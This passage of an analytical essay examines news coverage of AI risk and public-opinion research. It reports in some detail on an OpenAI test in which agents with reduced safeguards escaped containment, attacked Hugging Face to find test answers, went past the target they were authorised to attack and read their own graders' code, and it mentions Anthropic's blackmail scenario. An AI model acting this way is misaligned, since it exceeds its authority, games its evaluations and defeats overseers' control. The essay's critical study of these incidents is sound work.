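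The lack of outside comment is a more serious fault. Anthropic designed the scenario, ran it and interpreted the results. An independent researcher could have told readers whether the emails strongly steered the model toward blackmail, or whether a rate from such a contrived scenario is much of a guide to ordinary use. Three prominent stories are too few to judge the rest of the coverage, but they show that reporters on a deadline had room for the main caveats.

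### The Hugging Face incident

Researchers choose an experiment's design in advance and can usually finish the analysis before they announce the result, while a company may disclose an incident before it knows what happened.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent system had broken into its servers, but it didn't know who was running the system. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, with their safeguards reduced to measure the most they could do. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI called these findings preliminary.

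Here is how four early stories handled the announcement:

| Story | Says OpenAI had reduced the safeguards | Says the investigation was continuing | Quotes independent experts | Uses "rogue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* | No | No | Yes | Yes |
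| Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reduced safeguards are the most important part of the set-up, and two of the four stories left them out. Readers of those stories might assume that the ChatGPT on their phone could do the same thing. The reduced safeguards don't make the incident harmless, because OpenAI had relied on the isolated environment to contain the models, and that environment failed.

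Kahn and Forlini quoted ten people reacting to the incident, plus an older remark by David Sacks. Some of them gave reasons. For example, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University explained that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model for its defence because American models kept refusing its requests, which looked like requests for help with an attack. But several of the quotations mainly call the incident a "warning shot" or a "wake-up call". A sentence on the reduced safeguards would have helped readers more than another quotation of that kind.

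Axios, by contrast, reported that the agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend and that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But it quoted only OpenAI and Hugging Face, and it repeated OpenAI's description of its models as "hyperfocused" without asking anyone else whether that was a good explanation.

Rewriting also changed attributions. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) stated that OpenAI had said its agent "went rogue". Fatimah, who wrote her Deutsche Welle story from three agencies' reports, stated the same. Neither of OpenAI's two main posts about the incident contains the word "rogue". Fatimah also quoted the company's blog post as calling the test environment a "tightly controlled digital testing ground". That phrase isn't in the post, which calls it "a highly isolated environment". The meaning is close, but a reader would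 reasonably take the quoted words to be OpenAI's own.

A short rewrite of a news report can keep the essentials. Toohey (2026) based *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out*, a brief item for the blog Boing Boing, on a New York Times report. Toohey opens by saying that OpenAI switches off its models' "safety brakes" for this test. That overstates a reduction in safeguards, but it tells readers more about the set-up than Kahn and Forlini's much longer article did.

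### What OpenAI disclosed later

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, other AI executives were asking for more details. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The following week Hugging Face, the victim, published a 23-page report, which was valuable partly because OpenAI hadn't written it. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post the same week. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

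OpenAI's full account came on 26 August, in a technical report and a long summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It changed the story a good deal:

| Question | OpenAI's answer on 21 July | What it had disclosed by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Its security team found the activity | One team had seen related behaviour in late May, and staff who responded to an alert on 27 June let the tests continue |
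| Why did the models do it? | They were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, and many of the tasks may have been impossible |
| Which safeguards were missing? | The usual refusals and filters | Also the monitoring of the models' written reasoning |
| Which model did most of it? | It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | An internal research model that it never meant to release |

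The impossible tasks make the behaviour much easier to understand. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. These figures point to a circumstance that engineers can change, for example by rewarding a model for reporting that a task can't be done, whereas "hyperfocused" sounds like a personality trait.

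Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the report the same day. It led with the missed signs, which were embarrassing for OpenAI, and gave plenty of figures. For example, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords. It also explained how training might have encouraged the behaviour.

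The story left out the results of a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This comparison serves the same purpose as the control condition in the blackmail study. It suggests that the danger to ordinary users was much lower than the incident implied, although "could fall" describes a favourable case and OpenAI had a strong incentive to publish the result.

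OpenAI's summary is also incomplete. It describes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but doesn't give the number of agents that refused or joined in. Readers therefore can't tell whether refusal was common or rare.

More details emerged in November, four months after the break-in. A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), covered a further OpenAI report about five agents that had gained the highest level of access to parts of the company's internal research systems. Some repaired a broken test machine and then returned to the test, while others changed its settings or read the code that graded them. The columnist told this as a story about students cheating in an exam, but also explained the rules of the test, what each group of agents did and what their written reasoning contained.

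### Does the coverage contain more evidence than in 2023?

Reporters have more evidence to use than they did in 2023. In spring of that year, the biggest stories about AI risk concerned an open letter and a one-sentence statement, and neither was an account of something an AI system had done. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

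Some of this evidence reached readers. Axios' August story about the missed warning signs reports findings and their possible causes, and includes no expert forecast.

Comparing that story with the coverage of 2023 is only an illustration, because stories about incidents and stories about warnings would differ in any year. Another story from 2026 compares less favorably. The Next Web's story about a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September had only one technical statement among the ten risk statements coded earlier, although OpenAI's full report had been public for two weeks. A proper comparison would need a random sample of stories from each year, coded by people who didn't know the dates. For now, the safest conclusion is that more evidence became available and that some reporters used it well.

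Nearly all of the evidence also came from the companies, so a sceptical reader could still object that OpenAI chose which 19 cases to publish.

### Can AI "go rogue"?

The AP used the phrase "rogue AI models" freely at first. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that OpenAI had "blamed rogue AI models" for the attack. They also quoted Yoshua Bengio, who called the episode a "wake-up call".

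Two months later the AP Stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, advised against this kind of language. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its post of 23 September: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." AP told journalists to avoid giving AI systems human characteristics and to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

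Anika Collier Navaroli defended the advice in October in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because they had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would write that this child had "escaped containment". Her more serious argument is that companies hide the flaws people designed into their products when they describe those products as if they were people, and that journalists who borrow the language help them do it.

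Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, had made a similar objection in NPR's story. He pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and said that the AI had followed specific instructions.

Cools was right about the safeguards, but the records that OpenAI published a month later contradict the claim about instructions. OpenAI had told its models to attack a target inside the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the instructions covered the target and "not external HF". It paused, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message.

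Navaroli's analogy also has a weakness, because she explains the child's success by pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and the AP tells reporters not to attribute motivation to AI. If the comparison works, words about goals are useful for describing the software too.

That is roughly the reply from the other side. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. A chess player may say that a program "wants" to trade queens, and can predict its next move that way without any theory of its inner life. Words such as "goal" and "deceive" can summarise measured behaviour in the same way, as long as the researcher defines them:

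- **Goal:** the system keeps reaching for the same result by new routes when somebody blocks the old ones.
- **Deception:** the system's report to its user contradicts what its own written reasoning or activity log shows.

The Hugging Face incident meets the first definition. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had been using and rebuilt the system involved. On the day the team finished, the agents found another way onto the internet. Readers would expect this if told that "the agents were trying to get online", but not if told that "the software malfunctioned". An editor who banned words like "trying" would need a longer and probably less clear replacement.

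Other critics attacked the AP's statement itself. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that any definition of thinking must be bad if it excludes systems that can solve famous mathematical problems on their own. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make such confident claims about metaphysics. All three critics work for AI companies, but Rozenshtein has a point. Philosophers still disagree about whether AI systems think, and the AP didn't need to settle the question to advise reporters to describe what a system did and who built it.

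"Rogue" is harder to defend than "goal" or "deceive" because it has no agreed test. It might mean a system disobeyed an order, did something nobody had ordered, or caused harm. It also suggests the system was under reliable control until it broke away, which OpenAI's list of missed signs makes doubtful. Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that companies can be responsible for their models and still not fully control them. A reporter can state both points in two sentences: "OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards for a test and failed to contain the models. They then broke into another company's servers, which nobody had told them to do."

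### Does human-like language mislead readers?

Both sides assume that the choice of words affects what readers think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 718 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Each person read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as Netflix's film suggestions. Half the versions used human-like language. One included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

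People answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much their answers changed. Across the two technologies, the wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI and how people divided the blame for harm between the user, the developer and the AI system. The result for the remaining outcome was inconclusive.

A further 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. A single reading session left them with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

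The result on blame counts against Navaroli and Cools, whose main worry is that human-like language lets companies escape responsibility, but it doesn't refute them. The texts were neutral explainers, and a story in which a model "goes rogue" and attacks a company might shift blame even if a description of Netflix doesn't. Small effects could also build up over years of reading, as Hou and colleagues point out. But critics who say such language misleads the public now need evidence of their own. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, argues that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI, but they had no such effect in this experiment.

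### Using the guidance on stories about danger

Much of the published advice for AI reporters aims to stop them from overselling products, but most of it works equally well for stories about danger. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* comes from an analysis of more than 50 articles in five publications. Several of its pitfalls appear in the coverage above:

| Pitfall | Example |
|---|---|
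| Wrong claims about what a study found | Berkeley's headline about ten minutes of AI use |
| Treating company staff as neutral | Blackmail stories with no outside researcher |
| Repeating a company's own terms | "Hyperfocused" |
| Leaving out limitations | No mention of the reduced safeguards |
| Numbers without caveats | "96%" without the scenario that produced it |

Kapoor and Narayanan warned reporters against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon might. That was sensible advice about the educational software and medical tools in their sample, but it is now outdated. A reporter who followed it literally in 2026 could not accurately describe the Hugging Face incident, in which agents worked without supervision for days. Their broader concern, that such descriptions can hide the people who made the decisions, still applies.

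In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest describing computer systems by what people build or use them to do, and writing sentences in which people are the ones who act. This works well for "OpenAI reduced the safeguards" but badly for the break-in, because "OpenAI used its models to attack Hugging Face" would be false.

The AP's earlier guidance may be the most useful for stories based on company reports. Under it, journalists should not quote company representatives on the power of their technology without "providing a check on their assertions" (Poynter, 2023). OpenAI's statement that its models had carried out an "unprecedented" attack is such a claim, even though it is also an admission of failure. Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who wrote the guidance, told the Reuters Institute that coverage was in a hype cycle,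 or what some might call a doom cycle.

Reporters had such a check available in August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had investigated the models' behaviour independently and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. Axios' story that day didn't mention them.

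## What readers take from evidence and from warnings

Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording barely changed what people thought about AI. The choice between evidence and a warning might matter more. A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of two versions of a news story, one with test results and one with only a famous scientist's fears. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk, but several experiments come close.

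### Arguments shown to 500 people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read either one of ten arguments for AI risk or a control text, and estimated again.

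In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, but even the direction of this effect is uncertain. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and 175 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time.

The control text had the same introduction as the real arguments but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was third worst at raising estimates. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that someone has followed an argument. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

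Counterarguments seem to have had a much larger effect than the arguments. In the first, small round, each argument had objections listed beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. A split that lopsided would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates went up overall. People were not randomly assigned to rounds, so something else may have differed between them. If the effect is real, a reporter who adds a sceptical quotation for balance may cancel the effect of the evidence above it, whether or not the sceptic has a good point.

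The answer format also affected the results. Participants who chose from buttons, which included "<1%" and "1–5%", gave substantially lower estimates than those who typed a number or used a slider. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often, perhaps because they had trouble setting it to the same position twice.

AI Impacts calls this "a small and scrappy poll", says it was done without careful analysis or error checking, and found many of the answers hard to make sense of. The ranking of the arguments is rough because only about 45 people read each one, and about 16 of them would have changed their estimate.

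### Why an expert's number might reassure people

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven texts at raising readers' estimates. News stories use this argument more than any other when they quote a warning, so the result gives some reason to doubt that such quotations will persuade the public. However, one text had to come last, and with so few readers, chance may explain why it was this one.

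A reader who commented on the results suggested a better explanation, anchoring, which is people's tendency to move their estimates toward a number they have just been shown. The text mentioned that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but the participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so at least half of them had started above 5%. Someone who starts at 24% and moves a quarter of the way toward 5% ends up at about 19%. The same shift takes someone who starts at 1% only to 2%, because estimates below 5% have much less room to rise than those above it have to fall.

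Moving toward 5% could also be sensible, because someone who guessed 24% without much thought has a reason to lower that estimate after learning that specialists say 5%. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some people the argument with 5%, others with 30% and others with no number. If the number causes the shift, the 30% version should raise estimates. If people distrust appeals to authority, none of the three versions should persuade them. A fourth version could attribute the 5% to a random number generator, to test whether people defer to experts or move toward any number they see.

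The commenter also doubted that people believed the estimates they gave, since the world would look very different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. That seems right, and it is a reason not to give much weight to small changes in these estimates.

Through anchoring, news coverage could lower readers' estimates of AI risk while making them more worried. When Jacob Coxon's resignation brought p(doom) to a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called odds of 10% or 20% "chilling". Both figures are below the average that AI Impacts' participants gave before they read anything. A reader who would have guessed 24% could see "10%" in a headline and lower their estimate, but worry more because the person who said it works at Anthropic.

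Research on climate change offers a comparison, because campaigners have long publicised the finding that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested messages of this kind in 27 countries. The standard message substantially corrected people's beliefs about how many scientists agree. It only slightly changed their own beliefs and worry about climate change, and it did not directly increase their support for public action.

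The 97% figure for agreement among climate scientists is higher than most people's guess, so it can only raise their estimates. Expert surveys about AI risk give a median of about 5%, with answers spread across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, so journalists have no consensus to report. Climate scientists are also describing something they have measured, while AI researchers are forecasting. If near-unanimous agreement about a measured fact changes people's beliefs only a little, widely varying forecasts will probably change them less.

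### Real news items and the people who deliver them

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about extinction risks, has tested whether published articles and videos change people's views of those risks. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and divided them into seven groups of 50. Each group read or watched one item. Before and after, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

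| Item | Moved AI up their list or added it | Average rise in estimate, in points | Trusted the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 | Over 80% |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | Over 80% |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | Over 80% |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | Over 80% |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 | 62% |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 | 55% |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Not stated | About 4 | Not stated separately |

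In groups of 50, 52% is 26 people and 48% is 24 people. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is about 20 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.20

A four-point gap is therefore no reason to think The Economist's article works better than CNN's. The gap between The Economist and Fox News, about 22 points, is only just larger than the margin, and picking the highest and lowest of several groups to compare tends to produce a large gap.

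The Observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets are more effective. That may be true, but the items also differed in length, format, content and speakers. CNBC, CNN and Time featured well-known people or professors, and longer items tended to have larger effects. When trusted outlets also run longer pieces with more famous speakers, comparing seven groups can't separate the effects of trust, length and fame. The two Time articles are evidence against trust as the main explanation, since one produced the largest rise in estimates and the other produced one of the smallest. The Fox News video also raised estimates about as much as The Economist did, although Fox News was less trusted.

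An earlier round of the study, with 500 American and Dutch participants, raised the same problem. It included a CNN clip that did especially well, and commenters on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary explained this differently. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appears in the clip. The data don't show which is right. A third commenter warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal, and said that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative group would presumably have trusted Fox News more.

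In the earlier round the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise that AI Impacts found. This may be because whole articles and videos are more persuasive than a short argument. But neither round had a control group, so some of the increase may come from asking people about extinction, showing them something about it and then asking again, which makes it easy for them to guess what the researchers hope to find.

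The Observatory also reports that the share of people who mentioned AI before seeing any item grew by 178% between the two rounds, from 6.9% to 12.3%. The later figure is 178% of the earlier one, so the growth is 78%:

(12.3 − 6.9) ÷ 6.9 ≈ 0.78

Coverage of ChatGPT may well have caused some of that growth, as the Observatory suggests, but the second round, unlike the first, included no Dutch participants.

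Researchers can measure a messenger's effect by keeping the message the same and changing only who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Four groups each read a short positive or negative text about AI's effects on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the fifth group's average was 8.5.

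| Message | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when the news delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that people's responses depended heavily on the content of a message and hardly at all on who delivered it. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

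The experiment is weak grounds for concluding that a Nobel laureate's warning of extinction has no more effect than a reporter's. It tested whether it matters who passes on a finding, and did not cover warnings that offer a famous name instead of a finding. The scientist in the experiment was not a celebrity, the subject was energy use, and the news version reported scientists' findings, so people in both groups had reason to think that research lay behind the message.

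### An hour with one speaker

A public talk gives people far more of the argument than a news story can. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections as well as drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

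Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. How much people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
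| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Only two experts changed their minds, which is weak evidence that the arguments fail with people who know the subject. The experts may have already heard the arguments and made up their minds. The newcomers' result is more interesting, although it is based on only nine people out of 15.

About 180 people chose to attend, and those who filled in both surveys may have been the most interested. There was no control group. One of the researchers was the speaker, so participants may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. The results don't show how the same one-hour session would affect a random sample of newspaper readers.

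The AI Impacts and Harvard results suggest that an argument can still persuade people who hear objections to it. Estimates fell in AI Impacts' first round, where nobody answered the objections, and rose at Harvard, where the speaker could reply to each one. The groups were too different for this comparison to prove that the replies caused the rise, but a reporter who prints an objection should still ask the other side to answer it.

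### A danger people believe in but don't act on

Campaigners want people to act as well as to believe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

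Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only how messages compare with one another. People may have found all 18 convincing or none of them, and someone who picks a message about jobs may still believe that AI could cause extinction. Each theme's average also depends on very few sentences. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and three other sentences about extinction might have scored higher.

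Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction. They also report that news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with AI drew far more public interest than the extinction debate had. Both findings fit their explanation that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Their other explanation is that people avoid reminders of their own death, which would make talk of extinction self-defeating. This fits the first finding badly, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death.

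*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from before the September coverage. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, since a voter might care a lot and still put the cost of food first, but it is hard to believe that they all meant "likely" in the ordinary sense.

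### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Lennard (2026) made the same argument in The Intercept six days after Coxon resigned. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* argues that framing the future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages us to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich.

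This could mean that individual readers worry less about present harms, or that newspapers, governments and funders neglect them. Only the effect on individual readers has had a proper experimental test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines with opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

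The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capacity to cause them, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
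| Impact if they happen, second experiment (1–10) | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact if they happen, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1–10) | +0.07 | No |

The correction is necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and a few will look true by chance in that many tests. The result of −0.42 is the only real sign of distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

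Worry about one danger of AI may spread to others. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, negative texts about AI's energy use also made people more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. People in the experiments answered immediately after reading a few headlines. They could give every danger a high rating, but a newspaper's front page or a parliament's timetable has much less room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, concludes that the experiments weigh against the idea that individuals are distracted from present problems,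 but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The institutional version of the distraction argument has several steps, and each could fail. In Swoboda and colleagues' account, one step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and another is that it leads companies to steer public discussion toward the future. For each step, they ask whether the effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it could have both attracted the money and alarmed people about where AI was going. They also point out that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

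Lennard could still be right about governments or newspapers. But existential risk appeared in only about 3% of AI articles in the 27-country study up to late 2024, so it can't have crowded out much overall. September 2026 was different, so researchers could check whether stories about data centres, wrongful arrests or military AI became rarer in the weeks when extinction led the news, and whether legislators asked fewer questions about those subjects. A fall in those stories would support the claim, although a big war or an election could cause one just as easily.

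### Polls before and after September 2026

Polls taken after Coxon's resignation produced some alarming headlines. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll. The Express Tribune's summary mentions a "moderate risk". Someone who sees a moderate risk isn't necessarily afraid, so "fear" in the Common Dreams headline goes further than The Express Tribune's description.

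Neither headline shows that the news changed anyone's mind, because measuring a change requires an earlier answer to the same question. One question with a fairly long history is how concerned people are that AI might "cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) put it to more than 20,000 Americans in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause. The marketing website MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024.

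| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| YouGov (2023), November | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The seven-point fall during 2024 is larger than the margin of error of about four points, so concern about extinction fell while AI companies were growing quickly and newspapers were covering them heavily. Concern then recovered, but unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and a more recent survey, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The people in that survey may have answered before Coxon resigned. Even if they answered afterwards, it would be misleading to say that the news frightened Americans in general, because the rise was confined to one side of politics.

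Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. This rise came in the months after ChatGPT's launch, when the two warnings of 2023 also appeared. After three more years of news, the share was again 52% in June 2026.

Quinnipiac University's polls provide the clearest comparison of public opinion on either side of September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the university describes as little changed from its March poll. The September poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac does not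 compare that figure with an earlier answer, so it can't show a rise.

Concern about other aspects of AI may have risen in those weeks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18 to 21 September. A rise would not contradict Quinnipiac's findings, since people can decide that AI is more dangerous to the world without expecting more trouble from it in their daily lives.

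Even with better polls, the effect of news would be hard to isolate. Between March and September 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump called the danger a hoax, and an election campaign was under way. People also used AI at work or saw data centres built near their homes. Opinion was already changing in some respects before the resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, reported that views of AI were becoming more negative, and Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year.

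Hardly anyone in America could have missed the September story, so pollsters have no unexposed group for comparison. Those who did miss it probably follow the news less, so they would differ from everyone else even if the story had no effect. Interviewing the same people in early and late September would show who changed their minds, but it wouldn't separate the effect of Coxon's warning from the effect of Trump's reply. Separating them requires an experiment that shows different stories to different people.

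The wording of a poll question can also affect answers more than the news does. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, the same month as YouGov's large survey, and found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. YouGov's question makes a higher answer more likely because "concerned" can refer to how bad an outcome would be or how likely it is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand may reasonably say they are very concerned.

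The late September answers also bear on the distraction claim. After three weeks of heavy news coverage of extinction, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33% said AI agents. AI Impacts found the same preference. Its most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, not AI as a rival species.

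Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of the best-known warnings come from those leaders, so distrusting the speaker evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about the danger. Distrust may even add to their worry, if they think someone untrustworthy is in charge of something dangerous.

### Concern and understanding

None of these polls shows whether people understand why AI might be dangerous. A reader can be very concerned because a famous scientist is, or because of a film, without knowing any of the argument, and someone who understands all of it may be unconcerned because they think one step fails.

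An October 2025 survey suggests that many people hold views about AI that are hard to reconcile. Android Central reported on it under a headline about most Americans thinking AI will destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If a majority held each view, at least a tenth of respondents must have held both. The two views can be consistent, because an AI less intelligent than people could still start a nuclear war. But the usual argument for existential risk assumes systems that outperform people at planning and persuasion, so these respondents probably didn't have that argument in mind.

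Surveys that measure knowledge of AI usually do so by asking people to rate their own. In the 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In April 2023, YouGov also found more concern among frequent users of AI than among people who didn't use it. Using a chatbot every day teaches people what it can do, but not why a system might resist being switched off. Even among the AI experts in Field's survey, many had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

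How informed people feel isn't a reliable guide to what they have learned either. Every text in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge about AI and the environment, by about four to five points out of 100. At Harvard, people who had known little about AI risk became considerably more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Neither study tested what people had learned, but a short text may alert them to a question they had never considered, while an hour with a fluent speaker may leave them feeling they have mastered it.

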